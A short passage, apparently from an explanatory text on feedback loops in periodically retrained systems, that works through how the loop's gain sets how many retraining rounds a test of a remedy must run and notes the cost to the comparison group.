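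A test of any remedy has to last long enough for the loop to respond. At a gain of 0.8, 90% of a remedy's eventual effect appears after about ten rounds of retraining. At 0.95, it takes about 45 rounds, or nearly four years if the company retrains monthly. Meanwhile, the people in the comparison group go without the remedy, and outside changes are more likely to obscure the result.
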